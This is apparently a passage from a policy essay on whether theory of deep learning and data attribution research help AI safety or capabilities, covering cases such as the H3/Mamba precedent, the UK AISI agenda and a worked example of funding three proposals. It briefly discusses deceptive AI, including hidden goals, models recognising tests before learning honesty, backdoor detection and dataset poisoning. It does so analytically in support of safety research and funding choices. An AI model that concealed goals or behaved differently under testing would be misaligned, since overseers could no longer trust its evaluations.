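Here x is the steep direction, and its curvature c depends on the other weight, y. When c(y) exceeds 2/η, x bounces from side to side, overshooting further at every step. The gradient for y is ½ c′(y) x², which has the same sign whichever side x is on because x is squared. Every bounce therefore moves y towards lower curvature, until x settles down. Simon and colleagues report that Cohen and others have since modelled whole training runs as smooth descent plus a penalty on curvature, and matched real networks closely. The result covers several optimizers, but only when each step uses the full dataset.

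An engineer can find the largest workable learning rate without this theory by raising the rate until training diverges. The theory might help someone design a better optimizer, so it leans weakly towards capability. But a larger learning rate also strengthens the penalty, which affects which solution training finds. If researchers showed that flatter solutions were less prone to deception, for example, engineers could choose the learning rate with safety in mind, and this placement would change.

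### Results about what a model learns

The solvable model from the start of this reference's subject, a linear network that learns strong patterns before weak ones, gives an actual timetable. If a pattern of strength s starts at a small value a₀, it reaches half its final size at time

t = ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s).

With a₀ = 0.001, a pattern of strength 1 reaches that point at t = 3.5 and one of strength 0.1 at t = 23, taking almost seven times as long. A similar timetable for real models could be valuable to a safety team. If it predicted that a model would learn to recognise tests before it learned to be honest, the team would know to do both its honesty training and its testing early.

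A capability team could use the same timetable to decide when to introduce harder material. It could also try to change the order in which the model learns, since Simon and colleagues list several factors that strengthen the tendency to learn one component at a time, including smaller initial weights, greater depth and noisier batches. For ordinary skills, though, the team can test saved copies of the model instead. Theory is more useful for traits that nobody can test well, and most of those are safety traits. This would favour safety if the predictions held for such traits in large models, but nobody has shown that they do.

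Theories of feature geometry describe how a network arranges what it has learned. One well-established regularity is neural collapse. Late in the training of a classifier, the internal signals for each class cluster around a single point, and the points end up equally far apart, forming an equilateral triangle for three classes or a regular tetrahedron for four. Theorists can derive this arrangement from the usual loss and a mild penalty on large weights. This result doesn't help a training team choose settings. Interpretability researchers can't replace it with trial and error, because no score shows whether their tools have found the right feature.

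The safety value comes through tools that depend on geometry. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) used a direction in a model's internal signals to represent a trait such as "evil", then searched for the training examples that pushed the model in that direction. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on data that were half harmless and half bad, for example wrong medical advice or insecure code. Removing the examples that scored highest in the search and retraining greatly reduced the trait. This worked without a theory of why traits form directions. If some traits don't, safety teams could use a theory that identified them to decide when to distrust the method.

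The local learning coefficient doesn't show how to set up a training run, and its link to compression interests companies as much as safety teams. It may be more useful for safety as a way to correct arguments about deception. Some of these rely on the assumption that training favours whatever goal has the shortest description. Murfet told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that the coefficient can differ from description length because it also favours solutions that keep working when parts of them go slightly wrong. Training could therefore favour a longer but more robust solution. Murfet proved a version of this for simple computing machines, not for neural networks, and called its relevance to trained models speculation.

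The case that a theory result favours safety is strongest for estimates of rare outputs. If a failure has probability p per request, a tester who samples n requests has a probability of about e^(−pn) of never seeing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs about 3/p samples, or 30 million for a failure with a probability of one in ten million. AISI raises a related problem with methods for supervising AI. Their guarantees may cover all but a small fraction ε of cases, but in medicine or automated research a single error could do great harm. A theory that let developers estimate such probabilities without first observing the failures would improve decisions about release, even if only the largest developers had it. They could also use it to estimate how often a model solves a very hard problem, but they have many other ways to measure skill.

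### How data attribution changes category when it gets cheap

Compute requirements matter more for data attribution than for anything else in the table. The exact approach would retrain a model on every possible subset of its data, which means about a million training runs for 20 documents. MAGIC, the most accurate practical method, works backwards through one training run. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) checked four methods against 400 retrained copies of a small language model in their paper on *Bergson*, a free software library for attribution. MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the real effects, while the three methods that need less compute scored between 0.18 and 0.39.

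MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for every behaviour of interest. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to reduce this computation by estimating many behaviours together. Attribution takes so much compute that developers would mainly use it to investigate something serious. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC to find the training tokens from which a 7-billion-parameter model learned about biosecurity. When they removed the top 10% and retrained, the loss on biosecurity questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed tokens at random.

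*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes another safety success. Zachary Coalson and others traced toxic language in a small model back to its training documents. Dropping the worst half of the documents cut toxicity by only a third and noticeably damaged the model's fluency. When they instead traced the toxicity to individual tokens and suppressed the toxic passages during training, it fell by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to a billion parameters, with little loss of fluency.

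Cheap attribution has a different main use, which is choosing data to train better models. Fan and Jaggi (2026), in *DAiSy*, start from the standard score for a document, the overlap between two gradients:

score = (gradient on the document) · (gradient on the target)

Suppose the target gradient is (1, −1), and a document's score is the dot product of its gradient with the target's. A document with gradient (2, 1) scores 1, so a training step on it should lower the target loss. One with gradient (1, 3) scores −2 and should raise it. Earlier selectors computed this score for every candidate document, even those they discarded, and could use twice as much compute to choose data as to train on it. Training already computes a gradient for each document it uses, so Fan and Jaggi score those documents with little extra compute. They then fit a simple formula that predicts the scores of unseen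 documents from numerical summaries prepared in advance. The scoring adds about 5.6% to training compute.

A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose selection adds a fraction c to the compute per training token and reduces the tokens needed by a fraction s. The run then takes (1 + c)(1 − s) times the original compute, so selection pays for itself only if

s > c/(1 + c).

A selector that uses as much compute as DAiSy has to save 5.3% of the tokens to break even. One that uses twice as much compute as training has to save 67%, and one that uses 500 times as much, as in the induction experiment with susceptibilities, has to save 99.8%. Fan and Jaggi cite a 2023 study by Kaddour and colleagues in which the gains from such selection largely vanished once the compute used for scoring was included. A safety team doesn't have to meet this threshold, because finding the cause of a dangerous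 behaviour can be worthwhile even if it saves no compute.

Large developers are already interested. In *DataRater*, a Google DeepMind paper, Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to rate data by how much it speeds up learning. For one poorly filtered dataset, this cut the compute needed to match a billion-parameter baseline by 46.6%, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.9. Training the rater took 58% as much compute as training one such model, so the total savings would exceed that by the second model. Frontier developers would probably gain less, because they already filter their data carefully, and the rater helped only slightly on a dataset that people had cleaned beforehand. If they did get the same gain, it would equal nearly five months of growth in their compute, by the method used earlier for the Chinchilla rule.

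Simple methods are also hard to beat. In *DATE-LM* (2025), a classifier that looks for educational text chose pretraining data better than any attribution method tested. DAiSy beat random selection and several earlier selectors on models of up to 720 million parameters, but plain text similarity did about as well when there were only two to four times as many candidates as the model could use. Matlin and colleagues accept that attribution must beat such methods using the same total resources, including those used for discovery, and say their position fails if it can't.

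A fast, approximate attribution method tends to help capability first, because a rough ranking is good enough to raise average quality when mistakes on individual documents roughly even out. An exact method that needed less compute would help safety more, because a team trying to remove dangerous knowledge can't tolerate many misses. Quirke and colleagues recommend the most accurate methods for that job.

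Some approximations serve safety well. Kowal and colleagues scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds with a simple projection, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions, and the projection often removed harmful traits about equally well. *Influcoder* (2026) trains a small model to imitate influence rankings that take a lot of compute, and names two purposes, improving abilities such as reasoning and filtering out examples that cause harmful answers. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) reports that scores from small models correlate closely with those from larger ones, which reduces the compute needed for both safety and capabilities work.

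### Testing the sort on the UK agenda

AISI's learning theory agenda is a good test because it groups very different questions under one safety heading. Some would fit just as well in a company's plan for faster training. These include why certain batch sizes, learning rates and schedules outperform others, what momentum contributes, why normalization layers work so well, and how networks stay accurate when engineers store their weights with fewer bits. Another such question, which details of training change the scaling exponents, carries the most risk of spillover.

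AISI includes them because it wants to know whether the gaps between theoretical models and real training matter. A prediction about deception could fail if the theory left out something important about the optimizer. That is a fair reason to study momentum or batch noise in a safety project, but a weaker one for studying why one schedule reaches a lower loss if the researchers never measure behaviour.

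Other questions on the agenda clearly favour safety. One is how fast models forget their safety training when someone trains them further, and whether theorists can prove a limit on the rate. If each step of further training removed a fixed fraction of a safety behaviour, that fraction would have to stay below about 0.01% for 90% of the behaviour to survive 1,000 steps. With a proven limit, a company that lets customers fine-tune its models could decide how much training to allow with much less guesswork.

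AISI also asks whether training has distinct phases in which a model forms goals of its own, and at what scale any statistic that tracks hidden goals would jump. Another question is what a developer would need to record during training to reconstruct those goals afterwards. A training team couldn't use the answers to lower its loss, and a quick experiment wouldn't provide them.

Questions that link a training setting to a safety outcome are harder to sort. AISI asks which optimizers and architectures tilt a model towards helpful rather than deceptive behaviour, and whether some critical learning rate would guarantee that models trained to debate each other settle on honesty. Both questions name settings that a team can change, but they favour safety because the outcome is behaviour rather than loss. What a result predicts should therefore count for more than whether it names a setting. A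 question about whether the local learning coefficient can predict changes in "capability or honesty" favours neither safety nor capabilities as written, but would favour safety if researchers tested honesty first.

### Objections to sorting

Some researchers who want alignment funders to support a broad "science of deep learning" sort research by topic. They regard the difference between Adam and plain gradient descent as only vaguely relevant to alignment, and already well studied. They prefer to study whether training on human feedback gives a model the intended goal or a crude substitute, and whether anyone can predict deception before training. On balance, they expect this work to favour alignment. Topic is a sensible first filter and mostly agrees with the table, but it can't settle cases like data attribution, where the cost and main use change while the topic stays the same. A method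 for predicting abilities before training can also help a company plan its next product, even if the motive for developing it was safety.

Murfet doubts that anyone can sort this research reliably in advance. Experiments usually yield about as much as people put into them, but a theoretical advance can suddenly explain many things, so a judgement about spillover could look foolish six months later. Murfet told Filan that the Timaeus circle had thought hard about the problem and favoured directions with a good balance, but had no systematic way to work it out.

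According to Murfet, whether singular learning theory advances capabilities depends on what is holding AI back. If progress stalls for lack of some deep insight, a better theory of how data become structure could supply it, and the research might do serious harm. If developers can reach dangerous capabilities without such an insight, a little more theory adds little risk. Filan added that it also matters whether alignment needs theory. The case for theory is strongest if alignment needs it and capabilities don't, and weakest if the reverse is true. Murfet thought the evidence favoured the view that alignment needs theory more, since capabilities had advanced with almost none, and promised to reconsider if progress plateaued.

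AI progress has not plateaued, and the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic in 2026 suggests that developers can keep making progress without a deep theory. This supports Murfet's lower estimate of the risk. But a result can speed up AI development without being necessary for it, as the Chinchilla rule did.

More specifically, Murfet wrote in an online comment that understanding scaling laws could let people increase the exponents, or give smaller systems abilities that now appear only in larger ones. It could also help safety if, as Murfet suspects, scaling laws come from the sudden formation of new structures, such as concepts, during training. Murfet accepted the danger because we seem to know enough to build artificial general intelligence but not enough to align it, so "we have to take some risks". This argument supports taking some risks, but it doesn't mean every project should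 be treated alike. Work on how concepts form could help safety without also showing developers how to improve the exponents, though if Murfet's suspicion is correct, it would be hard to do one without the other.

The hardest objection is that control over what a model learns is itself a capability. In one set of experiments, Fan and Jaggi used data attribution to steer training towards five collections of reasoning and science questions. Someone could use the same method with examples of honest behaviour or of hacking instead. Matlin and colleagues warn that a map from data to abilities could guide attackers who want to poison a dataset or concentrate harmful skills. Quirke and colleagues had the same concern about their biosecurity experiment and did not release the final model.

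This objection means that no method of control is inherently safe. Such a method can still help safety and capabilities unequally, because its effect depends on the target someone chooses. Developers can test skill far better than honesty, so a general steering method will help capabilities more until safety researchers have better measures of honesty, concealed goals and rare failures to use as targets.

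## Deciding what to fund and what to publish

µP and the Chinchilla rule came out of company labs, so a funder can learn little from them about what happens when people publish research done for safety. The nearest documented precedent is an architecture for language models called Hungry Hungry Hippos, or H3, which researchers based mainly at Stanford University released in December 2022. They credited a paper by Anthropic's interpretability team as an inspiration.

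### What H3 borrowed

H3's designers wanted a language model that could work without most of its attention layers. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the arithmetic grows as n² for a text of n tokens. A state-space model carries forward a running summary of the text instead, and its arithmetic grows as n log n. Lengthening the text from 2,048 tokens to 32,768 multiplies n² by 256 but n log n by about 22.

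The summary also made early state-space models poor at recalling a particular earlier word. Anthropic's team had linked transformers' ability to learn from their prompts to induction heads, the components that continue repeated text. H3's designers built a small artificial test of this ability, which existing state-space models did badly on. They then added a layer that remembers recent tokens and a multiplication that compares tokens across the text. Interpretability research contributed a diagnosis here rather than a tool. A later architecture, Hyena, built on H3 and drew on the same Anthropic paper.

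Some people in the AI safety community concluded that interpretability research does more harm than good. One critic argued that any advance can serve either alignment or capabilities, and that alignment is harder and has fewer people working on it. The critic knew of only one new alignment method from interpretability, steering a model by adding a direction to its internal signals. The team behind it set out to understand models' values, whereas Anthropic studied transformers in general. The critic thought this explained the difference in results, because a broad search turns up whatever is easiest to find, which is mostly ways to improve capabilities.

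Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, thought H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction. Other researchers had credited interpretability for their architectures before, and as far as Chan knew, none of those ideas had improved the best models. But few new architectures last anyway, so a short run of failures is only weak evidence that interpretability research is safe, and a single success could outweigh those failures.

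H3 did not catch on, but Tri Dao, who had co-written the H3 paper, and Albert Gu simplified its basic block for their Mamba architecture, published in December 2023. They tested Mamba on an induction task. AI21's Jamba, Nvidia's Nemotron and IBM's Granite families have since included models that combine Mamba layers with attention. Commercial models therefore build on work that used the borrowed diagnosis, which makes the case somewhat stronger than it looked in early 2023. Still, Anthropic's paper probably didn't speed up their development by much. Researchers had tested networks on recalling paired items since at least 2014, and H3's designers used a test of that kind too, so they could probably have found the weakness without Anthropic's help.

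### Whether to publish

Worry about H3 prompted Chan and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, to ask in 2023 how much interpretability research people should publish. They found no general answer, but said researchers should weigh how easily each result would advance alignment against how easily it would advance capabilities. Researchers should first share results with a high potential to advance capabilities with a few trusted people and organisations, and can publish everything else widely. Chan and Hobbhahn expected a small number of decisions to account for most of the impact, so someone who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about whether publishing a major one is safe.

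Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks interpretability researchers may have to stop sharing results openly as the field advances. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Soares supports interpretability, judges that it isn't yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and accepts that secrecy now would slow the field's growth. But Soares expects researchers to come across serious capability improvements before they understand enough to make a real difference to safety. They would then need to share results only within a network of organisations committed to not using them to advance capabilities. Soares adds that stopping people from publishing direct capabilities research matters much more.

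Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside prefer to avoid the dilemma by choosing research that has little effect on capabilities, and measuring that effect. They calculate that if anomaly detection improved only in line with general accuracy, even a perfectly accurate image classifier would reach a detection score of about 88%, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector 100%. Safety researchers should therefore look for methods that improve safety more than gains in general accuracy would predict. They concede that safety research might one day require advancing capabilities, but they see more than a dozen lines of work that can easily avoid doing so. They also suggest splitting mixed goals into parts. Truthfulness, for example, combines accuracy, which is a capability, with honesty and calibration, which are safety goals.

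Others think this caution is unnecessary. They argue that improving training is hard and many people are already trying everything they can think of, so a researcher who isn't trying to improve it will almost never do so by accident. One defender of this view explicitly applied it to proving facts about machine learning and to statistical learning theory. It is a reasonable starting assumption for most research, but µP is a counterexample from this field, since it began as a study of feature learning. The assumption is more likely to hold for a theory of feature geometry than for one that specifies a learning rate.

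Both sides of the publication debate also cite the small number of people working on alignment. Supporters of openness say that publishing speeds up a small field proportionally more than a large one. Opponents say that the larger capabilities field will make more use of whatever is published. Which effect is bigger depends partly on what methods each field already has. If developers already have many ways to improve a model, one more adds little, while a safety team with no working method gains a lot from its first.

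### The options and what they cost

A funder has the most control before the research begins. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thinks the choice of project matters more than the rules for publishing, because researchers who have to hide their work could usually have done something better instead. Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, similarly advises against most work that is too risky to publish. The five questions about a result's likely use are one way to choose projects. But some risky questions also matter to safety. A funder who refused all work on optimizers would also refuse studies of whether a theory of deception holds under realistic training.

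Sharing results only with trusted groups allows more research but makes that research worse, because outsiders can't build on it or correct it. The Melbourne backdoor detector, the best safety result so far from singular learning theory's methods, came from outsiders who used published techniques. Besiroglu's team could correct the Chinchilla formula only because DeepMind had published a chart. A reply to Soares's essay makes the case that tools improve through thousands of small changes by the people who use them. Its author would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if, five years from now, everyone who trained models could easily look inside them. This argument applies well to software for measuring the local learning coefficient, but less well to a formula that a developer could use as soon as it was published.

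Secret results can also leak. If 50 people know a result and each has a 1% chance of passing it on within a year, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. A short delay is easier to enforce, but it helps only until another group finds the result. If another group would find it after 12 months, a six-month delay means developers get it six months early instead of 12. If another group would find it after two months, the last four months of the delay achieve nothing, and safety teams outside the trusted circle wait needlessly.

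It is hard to decide who should receive a result that is shared only privately. Many of the safety researchers who could use it work at frontier labs, and people disagree about how independent a lab's safety team is. Some think these teams choose their research freely, while others expect them to feel pressure to produce work that excites their colleagues, much of which will concern capabilities. A funder therefore can't be confident that a result shared with one team will stay there.

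Reviewers could decide case by case which results to hold back. They would need to know enough about training to spot a use that the author missed, and many people with that knowledge work for companies that would benefit. An organisation that reviews its own results also has an interest in publishing them.

Measurement would make such reviews depend less on opinion. For a theory of training, researchers could train small models with and without the new result, using the same compute, and report the change in loss alongside whatever they learned about safety. But a small test could miss a gain that grows with scale. The test is also capabilities research, and if researchers published a large gain, every developer would know what to try. It would make sense to show the funder such a measurement before publishing it.

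Finally, a safety funder can decline anything that general science funders would support. If the project had a chance r of getting money elsewhere, the funder's effect shrinks from pS − qC to

(1 − r)(pS − qC).

This rule saves money and limits the effect of a funding choice equally, whether the choice is good or bad. It cannot make a harmful project useful, and applying it requires guessing what other funders would have done.

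### What organisations have promised

On their project's Manifund page in 2023, Timaeus's founders promised a confidential risk assessment. They called the risk "quite low for the next year" but were less confident about the longer term. They declined to say how their research might accelerate capabilities, and planned a fellowship to study the question.

When Timaeus launched that October, it went further and promised to have "institutional forms" for handling the risk in place by the end of its research sprint. It also recognised that drawing more scientists into alignment could speed up capabilities. It answered that scientists were becoming interested anyway as the risks became more visible, so the open questions were when they would start to contribute and what they would work on. This argument about counterfactual delay is fair for recruitment in general, but it doesn't cover the particular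 skills a scientist learns from a particular programme.

In its 2024 proposal, Timaeus committed to assessing each project's risks and to publishing in the main conferences and journals unless a result posed too great a capability risk. Hoogland's final account of August 2026 covers the money and the research results but not the assessments. Timaeus may well have made them, and it had good reason to keep the details private. But donors can't tell from the account whether an assessment ever changed what Timaeus studied or published.

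The grantmakers had other concerns. Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, contributed $20,000 in 2023. Kidd's written reservations were about not fully understanding the research, Hoogland's youth, Murfet's short experience in AI safety, and whether the University of Melbourne would be a supportive home. They did not include capability risk, although Kidd cares about it in general and lists neglected projects with "a good safety/capabilities trade-off" as a funding priority. When Kidd funded Catalyze, which helps people start AI safety organisations, the grant came with advice that would also have suited Timaeus. It included weighing that trade-off for each project and adding a board adviser with experience of dual-use research, meaning research with both safe and harmful uses.

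Later reviews measured success in other ways. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (2025), Manifund's Jesse Richardson judged the grant by Timaeus's papers, its later funding, and its contact with other researchers, including talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Richardson counts those talks only as a benefit. They could help frontier labs make their models safer, but they are also an obvious route for spillover. Manifund's *regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) treats the first grants like shares in a start-up and values them at 53 times their cost because of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. That valuation reflects another funder's confidence in the work, not whether the work made AI safer or sped up its development.

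Resolution has taken over Timaeus's research with far more money. It plans to publish openly and quickly by default, "subject to dual-use review", but does not explain in its launch post who will do the review, what would fail it, or whether outsiders can check it. Publishing by default makes sense for Resolution because it wants others to build on its work and to hear if alignment looks infeasible. But it also plans to collect examples of good research judgement so that AI models can learn it, and hopes to work with AI labs to make models better at alignment research. A model that is better at choosing experiments would be useful to any lab trying to speed up AI, so the review should cover training data and software as well as papers.

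Neither the launch post nor Hoogland's account describes a result that a review delayed or changed. Funders could ask an organisation to report each year how many results it reviewed, who reviewed them, and how many it held back, altered or dropped. The report wouldn't need to reveal any secrets. If the organisation held back, altered or dropped nothing for several years, either the research was harmless or the review had little effect, and a funder would have reason to ask which.

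### Comparing three proposals

Suppose a funder can afford one of three equally expensive proposals. The first is to work out how the settings of a new optimizer should change as models grow. The second is to find measurements that show when a model enters a new stage of training. The third is to estimate the probability of harmful outputs too rare to observe in tests.

Let one point be the harm the funder sees in powerful AI arriving a month sooner. Safety teams gain from a result only during the counterfactual delay, since after that they would have had it anyway. The expected safety value is therefore the chance that they use it, times its value per month, times the delay in months. The expected speed-up is the chance that developers use it to train faster, times the lead it gives them, which can't exceed the delay. All of the inputs here are invented:

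| | Optimizer scaling | Training stages | Rare outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that safety teams use it | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Safety value per month of use, in points | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual delay | 2 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| **Expected safety value** | 0.02 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Chance that developers use it to train faster | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| Lead if they do | 1 month | 12 months | 1 month |
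| **Expected speed-up, in months** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| **Net value, in points** | −0.58 | 1.8 | 3.55 |

The rare-outputs proposal comes first and the optimizer proposal last. The speed-ups apply to an AI system that appears soon after the result and would be smaller for later systems.

The ranking is the same however harmful a funder thinks faster AI is, so funders who disagree strongly about acceleration could still agree on the best of these grants. If a month's speed-up did no harm, the values would be 0.02, 2.4 and 3.6. If the harm were ten times the original figure, they would be about −6, −3.6 and 3.1. The training-stages proposal stops being worth funding once the harm exceeds four times the original figure.

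The training-stages proposal's rank depends much more on two probabilities that nobody knows. If the chance that it gets used for safety is 20% instead of 10%, its value rises to 4.2 and it comes first. It overtakes the rare-outputs proposal at about 17%. If the chance that developers use it is 30% instead of 5%, its value falls to −1.2 and it comes last. The chance could be that high if Murfet is right that scaling laws come from the formation of new structures, because a theory of the stages might then help developers improve the exponents.

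Counterfactual delay can also reverse the order of the top two proposals. If someone else would produce the rare-outputs method within four months, its value drops to 1.15, below the training-stages proposal. This is a realistic risk for good safety ideas. For example, a grant for the backdoor detector that Timaeus never built might have achieved less than it would have seemed at the time, because the Melbourne team built one anyway.

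The same arithmetic can help researchers decide whether to publish. Suppose that sharing the training-stages result only with trusted groups would cut the chance that developers use it by two thirds and the chance that it is used for safety by 40%. With the original numbers, restriction lowers the net value from 1.8 to 1.24, so the researchers should publish. If open publication meant a 30% chance that developers would use the result, restriction would raise the net value from −1.2 to 0.24. Restriction is worthwhile only when the risk of spillover is already large compared with the safety value. An organisation that restricted everything as a precaution would lose value on most of its results.

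### How well anyone can judge a proposal

The calculation depends on guesses, and people are not very good at comparing research proposals. In *TASTE*, published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI models could pick the better of two safety proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. They estimated that people would match the experts' labels 77% of the time. Ranking three proposals takes three such comparisons, and if the errors were independent, a judge with that accuracy would get all three right only 46% of the time. The labels are also expert opinions, and nobody yet knows how often the preferred proposal would have led to the better research. Nor does anyone know how well experts can predict spillover, which the test did not measure.

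The best AI model matched the labels on 60% of the 92 pairs, only about two standard errors above chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored close to chance and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Models that can prove famous conjectures are therefore not yet reliable judges of which safety research to fund, and an organisation would be unwise to leave its dual-use reviews to them.

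A funder can respond by paying for a short pilot before making the large grant. In the example, suppose the chance that safety teams will use the training-stages work is either zero or 20%, with equal odds. The pilot could plant a harmful behaviour in small models and check whether the proposed measurements change before the behaviour appears. If it revealed which chance was right, the funder would choose training stages half the time, for 4.2 points, and rare outputs the other half, for 3.55. The average is 3.875, about 9% more than choosing rare outputs without a pilot. A real pilot would give a less certain answer and so be worth less, but it could still be worth running if it cost only a few per cent of the full grant.
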